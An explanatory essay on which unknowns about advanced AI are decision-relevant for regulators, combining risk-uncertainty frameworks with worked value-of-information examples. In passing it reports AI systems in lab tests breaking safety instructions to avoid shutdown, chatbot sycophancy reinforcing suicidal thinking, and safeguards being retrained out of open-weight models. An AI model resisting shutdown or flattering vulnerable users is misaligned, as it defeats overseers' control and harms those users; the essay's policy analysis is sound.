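# Identifying which unknowns about advanced AI must be resolved before regulating it

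## Why AI rules are written before the evidence is complete

Governments are writing binding rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) while much about its abilities, behaviour and effects remains unknown. Regulators of medicines, chemicals and aircraft also act before every question has an answer. The problem is greater with AI because developers release new models faster than researchers can study the old ones, and because some of the harms experts fear would be hard or impossible to reverse. Yet many open questions about AI have no bearing on any particular rule. A regulator has to work out which unknowns could change its decision, which of those can be resolved in time, and how to decide while the rest remain open.

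In policy debate, "advanced AI" mostly means the most capable general-purpose AI. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written under a mandate from the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, uses "general-purpose" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks rather than one specialised function. These include chatbots such as ChatGPT, as well as AI agents, which use software tools and carry out work in many steps with little human supervision. Such a system is built around a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. An automatic training process adjusts the weights. Engineers do not write the system's abilities in by hand, and developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do.

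This breadth makes the technology hard to regulate. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that an AI tool that only diagnoses disease fits within existing medical rules. A general-purpose model may answer a medical question in one conversation and write software in the next, so no single sector's regulator oversees all its uses. Some legislatures have therefore passed laws specifically on AI. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets transparency, copyright and safety requirements for developers of general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53 concerns developers' safety frameworks and incident reports, and a South Korean act covers "high-impact" systems in critical sectors. China published a voluntary governance framework in 2025. Most other governments regulate from a distance, if at all, because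 companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models and few states employ the technical staff to assess them.

### What regulators can decide

The lightest measure is a duty to disclose, like California's. To justify one, a regulator needs to believe only that the information is worth the effort of compiling it.

A duty to test AI models assumes that the tests give meaningful results. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, tells developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, secure them against theft or tampering, and report serious incidents. Bengio and colleagues caution that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use, a problem they call the evaluation gap.

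Under disclosure and testing duties, a developer can release a model unless the authorities find a reason to intervene, whereas under an approval scheme the developer must wait until the authorities are satisfied. The United Nations panel cites pharmaceuticals and aeronautics as industries with rigorous independent assessment, and finds that without an equivalent for AI, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. However, an approval body would have to specify how much risk is acceptable and what would prove that a model stays below that level. According to Bengio and colleagues, at the end of 2025 there was no established way to validate even the developers' own judgements on that point.

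Governments can also limit the publication of model weights. Some developers post theirs for anyone to download, which lets researchers examine the model, local firms adapt it and users keep sensitive data in their own hands. But nobody can recall the copies, and other people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The United Nations panel puts a developer's power to limit misuse of an open-weight model at "almost none". That power is greater for closed models, though still insufficient. A government therefore cannot reverse a mistaken decision to allow publication, while it can lift a restriction that turns out to be needless, though some research and use will have been lost in the meantime.

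The most drastic option is a halt to development. Some companies have written conditional halts into their policies. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had committed to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" risk level until safeguards met a matching standard, and Meta had made a similar commitment. A government that wanted to impose a halt would need its own trigger and a way to check compliance. It would also have to weigh the benefits that a halt would delay, such as those in drug design or cancer screening.

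### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), written by 96 experts, calls the difficulty common to all these choices an "evidence dilemma". It warns that measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible if AI's abilities jumped suddenly. The second edition makes a stronger case against haste, warning that early action can entrench rules that do not work and that some rules may do harm.

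In July 2026 the United Nations panel restated the dilemma with more emphasis on the risk of waiting. It wrote that policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions, but that by the time the evidence exists it might be too late to make them. The panel's statement and the two editions of the safety report are not three independent judgements, because Bengio chaired both editions and co-chairs the panel, and the panel cites the 2026 edition when it sets out the dilemma. The panel adds a broader membership, with 40 experts drawn from every UN region, and a wider survey of the evidence.

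The choice is less stark than the word "dilemma" suggests. The panel calls it "serious but not insurmountable", and in 2025 Bengio had already described two ways to soften it. A rule can take effect only when new evidence of a risk appears, or it can require developers to produce evidence of safety before they release a model. Researchers still dispute how much evidence a rule should need.

The UN General Assembly set up the panel in 2025, confined it to non-military AI and asked it to inform policy without prescribing any. Its main findings run as follows:

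- **Abilities and use.** More than a billion people use conversational AI every week. Abilities are improving faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them.
- **Benefits.** Gains in science, health, education and farming are real, but they depend on skills, infrastructure and institutions that many countries lack.
- **Harms.** Sexual deepfakes, AI-assisted cyberattacks and damage to users' mental health are already on record, and they fall most heavily on people who are already disadvantaged.
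- **Control.** Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not exist. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
- **Concentration.** The United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, and China 15%.
- **Governance.** More than 40 types of instrument are in use, from binding law to corporate codes, and few of them come with any measurement of whether they work.

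Bengio said at the launch that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. His statement does not include an estimate of how likely such harm is.

The panel also listed subjects on which it could draw no confident conclusion. They include AI's effect on jobs and economy-wide productivity, how much it helps non-state groups make biological or chemical weapons, its environmental footprint, and its cumulative effect on individuals and societies. On jobs, one study found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed effects near zero. The list also includes the effectiveness of governance instruments, so regulators are short of evidence about their own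 tools as well as about AI.

Governments routinely regulate things they understand only in part. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* by saying that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand." Taken literally, that would rule out most regulation. In practice, regulators need to work out what they must understand for each rule.

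### What each mistake costs

Thresholds based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, show how an early rule can go wrong. Some governance schemes place extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The choice was reasonable at the time, because regulators needed something they could measure and more training had gone together with greater ability. Developers then made large gains by letting finished models do more calculation while working on an answer, which can make a model more capable without bringing it any closer to the threshold. Bengio and colleagues say only that this technique "may challenge" such thresholds, and the caution is fair, since bigger training runs still improve models too. But a threshold written into a statute stays fixed until legislators amend it, and meanwhile it may miss models they meant to cover.

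The use of chatbots for mental health shows how people can be harmed while regulators wait for evidence. People turned to general-purpose chatbots for therapy and companionship well before researchers had established whether this was safe, and at least 24% of American adults now use them this way, according to the United Nations panel. Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and agree with them, which can reinforce paranoid or suicidal thinking in vulnerable users. Studies cited by the panel found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. The panel also links sycophancy to several deaths, and in one case a mother testified to the US Congress about the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot.

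Lawsuits allege that the chatbots contributed to such deaths, which is harder to prove than that a chatbot gave a harmful reply. Still, much of the evidence for a rule came from people whom an earlier rule might have protected. An early rule could still have been a bad one. The panel notes that a ban on all use by minors would cut children off from valuable educational and health applications and would do nothing for adults.

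### Why the evidence lags

Models change within months, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and bring into effect. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubled every four to seven months. Over a two-year legislative process, that rate would multiply the length by about 11 to 64. Scientific assessments also go out of date quickly. The first safety report was finished on 5 December 2024, and before it came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio and many other experts had thought out of reach. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained abilities since the risk assessments were written. The problem is worst for studies of slow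 effects, such as dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a skill, because the model may be obsolete before the results arrive.

A second difficulty is that developers hold much of the data. They know what went into training, which safety problems arose and how the model did on internal tests, and they often have stronger models in-house than any they have released. Some of this secrecy is justified, for example to protect intellectual property or keep a model secure, but it means that government experts see mainly the test results that companies choose to share, from methods that the companies largely designed. Outsiders can seldom check these results by repeating the work, since building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. For open-weight models, often nobody has the usage data, because people can run downloaded copies out of the developer's sight.

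Finally, some of the feared harms have no precedent. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been so many, but no one has a comparable record of AI systems escaping human control or of people creating pandemics with a chatbot's help. For these risks, Bengio and colleagues had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical argument, which leave room for informed people to disagree widely. When the first edition of their report appeared, some experts considered loss of control within the next several years implausible and others thought it likely. Direct tests are sometimes out of the question too, because fully testing whether a model can help build a weapon might involve building part of one. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models without proof that the danger was real, because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful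 help.

Waiting helps with some of these problems more than others. A law can quickly compel a company to hand over test results. More time may bring better studies of harms already under way, provided that the models do not change too much in the meantime. Decisive evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened might not exist until it happens.

### The order of the work

A regulator can still proceed methodically when the evidence is incomplete. The first step is to write down the available options, the date by which someone must choose, and how hard each option would be to reverse. The regulator then lists what nobody yet knows about the technology, its effects and the rule itself, and asks of each unknown whether any plausible answer would make a different option best. For example, whether AI will raise productivity across the economy is a large and unsettled question, but no likely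 answer would change the case for making developers report serious incidents. Money and time should go to the unknowns that could change the choice, and people other than those who produced the new evidence should review it. When the date arrives, the regulator chooses even if some questions are still open.

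## Policy-critical ignorance and ordinary uncertainty

There are very different kinds of uncertainty about advanced AI. Researchers can measure how often a chatbot gives harmful advice, but they have no comparable way to find out how likely AI systems are to escape human control. A regulator who treats these as the same kind of uncertainty will probably spend too much on refining numbers that are already good enough.

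### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for doubt that people can measure and "uncertainty" for doubt that they cannot. With a risk, people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with house fires. A business that faces many such cases can treat the losses as a fixed cost. Uncertainty arises when a situation is too unusual to have a group of similar cases. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, who would learn little by counting how many other extensions had succeeded.

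Knight recognised that the line between the two is not sharp. Nothing is wholly unique, so people can always find a group of "similar" cases if they define similarity loosely enough. New AI models fall somewhere in the middle. A developer can compare a model with its predecessors, but the comparison is useful only to the extent that the new model behaves like the old ones.

### Stirling's four conditions

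Knight's distinction concerns probabilities. Andy Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, adds the question of whether people can say, and agree on, what the outcomes are. Combining the two gives a matrix of four conditions:

| | Outcomes well characterised | Outcomes disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **No firm basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

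An AI tool that looks for one disease in medical scans is a case of risk, as long as hospitals use it on patients like those in its trials. Doctors know what errors it can make, and the trials show how often it makes them. There is uncertainty about whether a chatbot would enable a novice to make a biological weapon, because experts can describe the outcome but have no firm basis for estimating its probability.

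Ambiguity can persist even after an event, when people agree about what an AI system did but disagree about what the harm was, and so about what a rule should prevent. In 2015 Google's image-tagging software labelled an African American couple as gorillas. *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (White and Lidskog, 2021) discusses the case using the AI researcher Kate Crawford's distinction between harm from the unequal distribution of some benefit and harm from the way a system portrays people. Google could stop the error by removing the tag, but that would not deal with what the label means, given the history of racist science.

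Ignorance is the condition in which "we don't know what we don't know". Stirling's examples include the damage to the ozone layer and the cattle disease BSE, where regulators failed to foresee the mechanism of harm, rather than just miscalculating its probability. Nobody can give a current example for AI, because a danger that someone can describe no longer belongs in this category. In hindsight, the training-compute thresholds come close to being an example, since they made no allowance for abilities that models would gain after training.

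Stirling presents the matrix as an aid to thinking rather than a classification, because the four conditions usually occur together. For instance, the weapons question also involves ambiguity about how much help counts as "meaningful".

The matrix is useful because its conditions call for different remedies. More measurement can turn uncertainty into something closer to risk, but it may do nothing for ambiguity. On ambiguity, Stirling refers to work in rational choice theory, whose best-known result is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Suppose that three groups rank three policies from best to worst. The first group's order is disclosure, testing, approval; the second's is testing, approval, disclosure; and the third's is approval, disclosure, testing. Two of the three groups then prefer disclosure to testing, two prefer testing to approval, and two prefer approval to disclosure. No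 option beats both of the others, and further facts about AI will not help unless they change a group's ranking. Stirling's earlier essay *Keep it complex* (2010) concludes that a definitive "science-based" decision is a contradiction in terms under these conditions. That goes further than the theorem, since in practice people's rankings often do not form a circle like this.

Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, also uses categories from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to ask which kinds of uncertainty more information can resolve. It may resolve uncertainty about facts, but not necessarily about what is possible or where the problem begins and ends, and it does little for uncertainty about one's own values. Nordström concludes that public policy on AI as a whole involves "great uncertainty", which time and new information cannot be expected to resolve. That conclusion is too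 broad to guide a particular decision. For example, an agency considering a fraud-detection system can run a trial to find out how often the system accuses innocent people, though the results won't determine how many false accusations the agency should accept.

### Ignorance of ignorance

People can also be unaware that they are ignorant. Ravetz, in *The Complementarity of Knowledge and Ignorance in Science* (1993), calls this "ignorance of ignorance", or "ignorance-squared", and traces it to the way scientists work. Researchers make progress by choosing problems they can solve, and their training teaches them to overlook the rest. Funders also contribute, because their choices reflect values and society goes without whatever the rejected projects would have found. Ravetz's example is a society that cares more about high-tech medicine and nuclear power than about occupational health and alternative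 energy, and so remains ignorant about the last two. One symptom of ignorance-squared is that a figure is reported with more decimal places as the measurements behind it get worse.

Ravetz warns that this kind of ignorance can give whole communities a false sense of security, and that the experts who helped maintain it lose credibility when it breaks down. A developer's safety report could have the same effect. Readers who see good results on every test might conclude the model is safe, even if the developer never tested for the ability that matters most.

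In *Usable knowledge, usable ignorance* (1987), Ravetz proposes "usable ignorance" as a remedy. He starts by admitting that the truthful answer to questions such as what will happen to the biosphere is often that we do not know and will not know. Scientists can make such ignorance usable through self-criticism and quality control, and by finding better ways to bring incomplete science into policy debates. For example, if a developer discloses that it has never tested a model working unsupervised for several days, a regulator can order the test or forbid that use in the meantime, which it would have no basis to do if the developer said nothing.

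White and Lidskog apply similar ideas to AI, arguing that ignorance is a regular part of every decision about regulating it, as well as a deficit to overcome, because everyone's knowledge comes from a limited position. They use the term "non-knowledge" for efforts to understand ignorance in order to guide future action. They also stress that AI systems are hard for even developers and researchers to comprehend. This limits what disclosure laws can achieve, since a company can disclose only what it knows. White and Lidskog conclude that allowing for ignorance would make regulation more modest, plural and robust. They base this on a literature review and don't compare regulators who took this approach with those who did not, so the gain in robustness is plausible but unproven. A regulator who accepts that some ignorance is permanent must still decide which unknowns to tackle first.

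### Uncertainty and stakes

The seriousness of an unknown also depends on what people stand to lose. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, combine the two considerations in a diagram. Its horizontal axis shows "systems uncertainties", meaning how hard it is to understand or manage the complex system in question. The vertical axis shows "decision stakes", meaning the costs, benefits and value commitments of everyone involved. Three zones spread outwards from the corner where the axes meet:

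- **Applied science**, where uncertainty and stakes are both low. Standard routines are enough, and any competent person who repeats the work should get the same result.
- **Professional consultancy**, where either is moderate. The work calls for personal judgement, as in medicine or engineering, and two competent people may reasonably reach different conclusions.
- **Post-normal science**, where either is high. In the typical case facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent, and Funtowicz and Ravetz want people beyond the specialists to help check the evidence.

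The horizontal axis runs through three levels of uncertainty. Suppose a model solves 62% of the problems in a test of hacking skill. If the testers ran it again, they might get 60% or 65%. This is technical uncertainty, or inexactness, and ordinary statistics can handle it. The score may also be a poor guide to what the model could do against a real company's network. This is methodological uncertainty, or unreliability, and someone with experience has to judge it. Finally, the testers may have failed to imagine the kind of attack the model is best at. Funtowicz and Ravetz call this level epistemological and describe it as the "border with ignorance". Running the same test a thousand more times would reduce only the technical uncertainty.

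A decision is possible even when uncertainty is high. Funtowicz and Ravetz cite lead in petrol, where people eventually agreed that the danger to public health was unacceptable although the environmental and epidemiological evidence was still inconclusive. They also argue that cities must begin preparing for rising sea levels long before forecasts are firm, and that waiting for all the facts "would be another form of imprudence". Issues also move between zones, because debate clarifies positions and prompts research that brings in new facts.

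The diagram is more useful for describing an issue than for deciding what to research. Its axes have no units, so two people can place the same issue in different zones. Almost any proposal to restrict advanced AI would fall in the outermost zone, and so would every question related to it, whether or not the answer matters to the decision. A regulator with a limited budget needs to sort the individual questions by whether their answers matter.

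### Three tests

A regulator can do so by asking three things about each question:

1. Could an answer change the choice between the available options?
2. Does present evidence support a probability, or a range, that informed people accept?
3. Is the decision costly to reverse, or due soon?

A question is decision-relevant if its answer could change which option is best. "Policy-critical ignorance" is a working term for not knowing the answer to a decision-relevant question when the evidence supports no agreed probability and the decision is hard to reverse or due soon. Uncertainty is ordinary if standard methods can express it as a range or probability, or if no answer would change the choice.

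Exactly how often chatbots respond harmfully to people who use them for mental health support is an ordinary uncertainty. Better studies might revise the 9% that the United Nations panel cites to 6% or 13%, but a regulator deciding whether chatbots must refer suicidal users to human help would probably say yes in either case. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, separates uncertainty, a state of knowledge, from variability, the real differences between cases. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018) explains that more research can change uncertainty but not variability. Some of the spread in the chatbot figures would be variability, because chatbots and their users differ, and even a perfect study would find a range.

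By contrast, the question of whether an open-weight model would substantially help novices make a biological weapon passes all three tests for policy-critical ignorance. The answer could decide whether a government should restrict publication of the weights. The United Nations panel could not reach a confident conclusion, and publication cannot be undone.

Whether an unknown is policy-critical can depend on the decision being made. Experts' disagreement about loss of control is policy-critical for a government considering a halt to development, because resolving it could decide the matter and a mistake in either direction would do great harm. The same disagreement hardly matters to a government considering whether developers should report serious incidents, since reporting takes little effort and is useful even if loss of control never happens.

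A question can also be relevant and unsettled without being policy-critical. Suppose a regulator wants to reduce emotional dependence on chatbots and cannot tell whether hourly reminders that the user is talking to a machine would help. The answer would affect the choice, and evidence on slow effects such as dependence is thin. But the regulator can require reminders for a year, compare users who saw them with users who did not, and drop the requirement if they don't help. The question is therefore not policy-critical, as long as no deadline forces a permanent choice.

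These tests work only on questions that somebody has asked. Unasked questions can also be policy-critical, and may be the most dangerous kind. EFSA's guidance notes that consulting more experts or gathering more data can reveal issues that nobody had considered, which raises uncertainty. A regulator should not take such a rise as a sign that the research failed.

### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in, object to this distinction because they think people can assign a probability to any event, however unusual. Their classic argument is that the odds people will accept on a bet reveal how likely they think an event is, and that if those odds break the rules of probability, an opponent can offer them a set of bets on which they are certain to lose money overall. Regulators cannot avoid betting, because anyone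 who permits a model's release is acting as if the chance of disaster were low enough to accept, whether or not anyone has put a number on it.

Knight had already conceded much of this. He wrote that in a single case, whether the doubt is measurable makes no difference to how people act. Someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would have to bet as if the two colours were equally likely, even if the true ratio were three to one. Stirling resists the Bayesian view and quotes Bruno de Finetti, a leading Bayesian, who wrote that probabilities "do not exist". But de Finetti meant that they exist only in people's minds, which is a reason to think that people can assign them to unique events.

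The objection does establish that a lack of data does not entitle a regulator to treat a danger as if its probability were zero, or to refuse to compare the options. It also establishes that a probability can be assigned even when there is no agreement on what it is.

When experts disagree about the probability of a harm, a regulator has to decide how to combine their estimates. Suppose a rule is justified only if the chance of some harm exceeds 10%. One expert puts the chance at 1% and another at 30%. The simple average is 15.5%, which is high enough to justify the rule. If the regulator gives the first expert three times as much weight, the average falls to about 8%, which is too low. Another common method, which multiplies the two experts' odds and takes the square root, gives about 6%. Probability theory does not determine which weights or method to use, so the regulator's choice determines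 whether the rule is justified. If the experts had said 15% and 60%, the average would have exceeded 10% under any weighting, so their disagreement would not have affected the decision.

Bayesians can reply that opinions tend to converge as people share evidence, and they often do where evidence accumulates. But a regulator may have to decide about the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe before there is much evidence to share. Outcomes that nobody has imagined are even harder to assess, because an expert can assign a 5% probability to "something else" but cannot say how much damage it would do or which rule would prevent it.

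Ravetz is too harsh in dismissing most attempts to tame uncertainty with mathematics as diversionary tactics, since the calculation above shows when a disagreement matters. The danger is reporting one number and hiding the spread. Stirling reviewed 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude, enough to justify almost any ranking of the technologies.

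EFSA's guidance offers a better model. It recognises that there is no single "true" uncertainty, that experts may legitimately differ, and that any differences remaining after discussion are relevant to the decision. EFSA's expert panels normally seek a consensus but can publish minority opinions. According to Stirling, the Bank of England's interest-rate committee goes further by reporting its members' individual recommendations and the reasons for their differences.

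Officials may doubt that politicians can use advice in this form. When Stirling and colleagues mapped the conflicting views of science advisers on genetically modified crops, British civil servants told him that the results would be "absolutely no use". But when he presented the alternatives to Mo Mowlam, the minister responsible, she immediately saw the value of having them set out.

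## How to test whether an answer would change the decision

The first test is the only one of the three that a regulator can carry out with arithmetic. In the 1960s, researchers in business and engineering worked out how to calculate the value of an answer to someone making a decision. The value is how much the answer would reduce the expected loss by allowing a better choice. The calculation is short, and Howard and Matheson (1984) note in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* that most of the effort in practice goes into formulating the right problem and interpreting the results.

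### Writing the decision down

In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) list what the analysis needs: the acts the decision maker wants to compare, the states of the world that might be true, the experiments that could be run first, the possible results of each experiment, a number for how good or bad each combination of these would be, and the probabilities. They think it hopeless to look for the best of all possible courses of action, so the decision maker begins by picking a few "reasonable contenders" by intuition. If only one contender remains, there is nothing left to calculate.

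A regulator should take particular care over four things:

- **Options.** These include doing nothing, and any temporary measure that could apply while a study runs.
- **Deadline.** A study that reports after the deadline cannot affect the decision, however good it is.
- **Who bears each loss.** The cost of a testing duty falls on developers and their customers, while an attack would hurt people who may never have used the model. A single total hides this, so officials should record each group's share before adding them up.
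- **Reversibility.** Officials should note what it would take to undo each option.

The losses also have to be in a common unit. For a harm without a price, Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest asking how much the decision maker would give up to avoid it. In their medical example, a clinic director chooses between an old drug and a new one with unpleasant side effects. The director decides how much higher the new drug's cure rate would have to be to make up for the side effects, and subtracts that margin from that rate before comparing the two drugs.

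The following example and its numbers are invented. A government is choosing a five-year rule for AI models that might help novices with dangerous biology. It doesn't know whether the help is large or small, and its advisers put the probability of large help at 0.2. The losses are in arbitrary units.

| Option | Loss if help is large (probability 0.2) | Loss if help is small (probability 0.8) | Expected loss |
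|---|---|---|---|
| No new duty | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Testing and disclosure | 60 | 3 | 14.4 |
| Approval before release | 20 | 15 | 16 |

If the help is large, most of the loss is harm to the public. If it is small, the loss consists of compliance costs for developers and delays for people who would have benefited from the models. The government calculates the expected loss by multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results. For testing and disclosure, this is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 3 = 14.4, the lowest of the three options, so a government that had to decide today would choose testing and disclosure. If it knew how large the help was, it would instead choose approval if the help were large and no new duty if it were small.

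### The value of perfect information

Suppose an infallible adviser can tell the government which case is true. If the help is large, the government will require approval and lose 20. If it is small, the government will impose no duty and lose nothing. The expected loss before the adviser answers is therefore 0.2 × 20 = 4, compared with 14.4 without the adviser, so the answer is worth 10.4.

This difference is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). If L(d, θ) is the loss from option d when the true state is θ, and E is the average over the states weighted by their probabilities, then

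EVPI = min_d E{L(d, θ)} − E{min_d L(d, θ)}

where min_d means the lowest figure among the options. In the first term the government chooses before it knows the state, and in the second it chooses afterwards.

Raiffa and Schlaifer also derive this figure from "opportunity loss", which other writers call regret. It is the difference between an option's cost and the cost of the best option in the same state. For testing and disclosure, the difference is 40 if the help is large (60 − 20) and 3 if it is small, so the expected opportunity loss is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 3 = 10.4. The value of perfect information is therefore the expected cost of the mistakes the government will make if it acts on what it knows now.

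No real study is infallible, so the figure is the most that any study could be worth. If a proposed study would cost the equivalent of 11 units, the government can reject it without asking how accurate it is. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, made this point in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory* (reprinted in Howard and Matheson). He called perfect information "clairvoyance" and compared it to the Carnot engine, the ideal engine against which engineers measure real ones.

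Howard was reacting to attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of information outside communications. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, so if losing all one's money on the stock market is as likely as having whale steak for supper, news of either carries the same amount of information. Howard argued that a theory that ignores consequences cannot describe how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision.

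His own example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anywhere from 0 to 2, with every value in each range equally likely. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own costs would raise the expected profit by 1/96, whereas knowing the rival bid would raise it by 27/96. The second range is only twice as wide as the first, but the information is 27 times as valuable, because a company that knows the rival bid can control whether it wins the contract. A regulator who ranked unknowns by the width of their ranges would miss this difference in value.

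### The value of an imperfect study

Now suppose the government can commission a study that detects large help 80% of the time and correctly reports small help 90% of the time. It will report "large" with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. The help really is large in 0.16 of that 0.24, so a report of "large" raises the probability of large help from 20% to 67%. A report of "small", which has probability 0.76, lowers the probability of large help to about 5%.

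The government then chooses again. After "large", approval has the lowest expected loss, at 18.3. After "small", having no new duty is best, at 5.3. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two reports gives 0.24 × 18.33 + 0.76 × 5.26 = 8.4. The study lowers the expected loss from 14.4 to 8.4, so it is worth 6.0, a little over half the value of perfect information. In general, if x is the study's result, the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is

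EVSI = min_d E{L(d, θ)} − E_x{min_d E{L(d, θ) | x}}

where the inner average uses the probabilities as they stand after the result. Subtracting the cost of the study gives its net benefit. Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020) give the same formulas in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, but in terms of benefits to maximise rather than losses to minimise.

The 6.0 is an average over four possible outcomes, and in two of them the study makes things worse:

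| True state and result | Probability | Change in loss compared with testing and disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Large help, study reports "large" | 0.16 | 40 lower |
| Large help, study reports "small" | 0.04 | 40 higher |
| Small help, study reports "small" | 0.72 | 3 lower |
| Small help, study reports "large" | 0.08 | 12 higher |

There is a 4% chance that the study wrongly reassures the government, which then drops all duties and loses 100. Without the study, it would never have lost more than 60. Howard found a similar effect in a 1967 follow-up paper, where a company that learns the lowest rival bid can expect a higher profit but also takes on a new 1-in-16 chance of losing money. Calculations like these assume a risk-neutral decision maker, who cares only about the average outcome. A government that especially fears the worst outcome might value this study at less than 6.0, or might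 keep testing and disclosure in place even after a reassuring result.

### Switching points

The 20% in the example is a single estimate, and experts on a real danger of this kind would probably disagree about it. Officials can instead leave the probability open and work out where the best option changes. If p is the probability of large help, no new duty and testing have equal expected losses when

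100p = 60p + 3(1 − p)

which gives p = 3/43, or about 7%. Testing and approval are equal when

60p + 3(1 − p) = 20p + 15(1 − p)

which gives p = 12/52, or about 23%. No new duty is therefore best below about 7%, testing and disclosure between 7% and 23%, and approval above 23%.

A dispute between experts matters only if their estimates fall on different sides of a switching point, the probability at which the regulator's decision would change. If the switching point is between 20% and 30%, for example, a dispute over whether the probability is 10% or 30% matters, but one over whether it is 10% or 20% does not. Forecasters have a related measure of how informative a question is, but even an answer that moves the probability a long way has no value to a regulator unless it moves it past a switching point.

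People who disagree about the rule may still agree about whether to commission the study. The next table repeats the calculation for five starting probabilities.

| Starting probability of large help | Best option now | Value of the study | Best option if it reports "large" | Best option if it reports "small" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No new duty | 0.02 | Testing and disclosure | No new duty |
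| 10% | Testing and disclosure | 3.8 | Approval | No new duty |
| 20% | Testing and disclosure | 6.0 | Approval | No new duty |
| 30% | Approval | 5.2 | Approval | Testing and disclosure |
| 60% | Approval | 0 | Approval | Approval |

The experts at 10% and 30% want different rules today, but both should be willing to pay up to 3.8 for the study. If it found "large", both would require approval. If it found "small", they would still disagree, with one wanting no new duty and the other wanting testing and disclosure. Someone who starts at 60% would require approval whatever the study found, so has no reason to pay for it.

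A regulator can also use switching points to work out how good a study has to be. If the study detected large help only half the time, a finding of "small" would lower the probability of large help from 20% to about 12%. That is still above the 7% switching point, so the government would keep testing and disclosure. To justify having no new duty, the study would have to detect large help at least 73% of the time. Before commissioning the study, a regulator can ask the researchers whether they can meet that figure. If they cannot, a reassuring result will not be enough to lift the duty, although an alarming one could still justify requiring approval.

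### An unknown that does not matter

The same method can show that a question is not worth pursuing. Suppose officials estimate that the loss from approval would be 15 if the help turned out to be small, and an economist offers to refine that estimate, saying the true figure is between 14 and 16. With the other figures unchanged, the expected loss from approval would be between 15.2 and 16.8, which is always more than the 14.4 from testing and disclosure. The refined figure wouldn't change the choice after the biology study either, since officials would still choose approval if the study reported "large" and no new duty if it reported "small". The economist's work would therefore have no value for this decision.

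The result would be different if the cost could be below 13, because approval would then be the best option today. If the cost were equally likely to be 11 or 19, the average would still be 15. At 11, the expected loss from approval would be 12.8, which is 1.6 less than from testing and disclosure. At 19, the government would keep its original choice. Learning the cost would therefore be worth half of 1.6, or 0.8. This question would deserve some attention, but much less than the one about biology.

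When a decision involves dozens of unknowns, analysts simulate it on a computer. They assign probabilities to each unknown's possible values, draw one value for each unknown at random, calculate the loss from every option, and repeat this perhaps 10,000 times. The option with the lowest average loss is the best choice on present knowledge. The average of the lowest loss in each draw is the loss the government could expect with perfect information. To value the answer to one question, analysts fix that unknown at one value, average the losses over all the others, note which option is best, and repeat for its other possible values. The expected reduction in loss from knowing that answer before choosing is called the expected value of partial perfect information.

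The value of answering several questions together can differ from the sum of their separate values. In Howard's bidding problem, knowing both the company's costs and the rival bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of 28/96, because a company that knows both can avoid every loss. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, by Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020), accordingly advises analysts to value questions as a group if one study would inform them all.

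### The cost of delay

Suppose the study takes one year of the five instead of no time, losses build up evenly, and the government can change the rule freely when the result arrives. If the government imposes no duty in the meantime, the loss is a fifth of 20, or 4, in the first year and four-fifths of 8.4, or 6.72, over the remaining four, for a total of 10.72. If it requires testing and disclosure in the meantime, the first-year loss falls to 2.88 and the total to 9.6.

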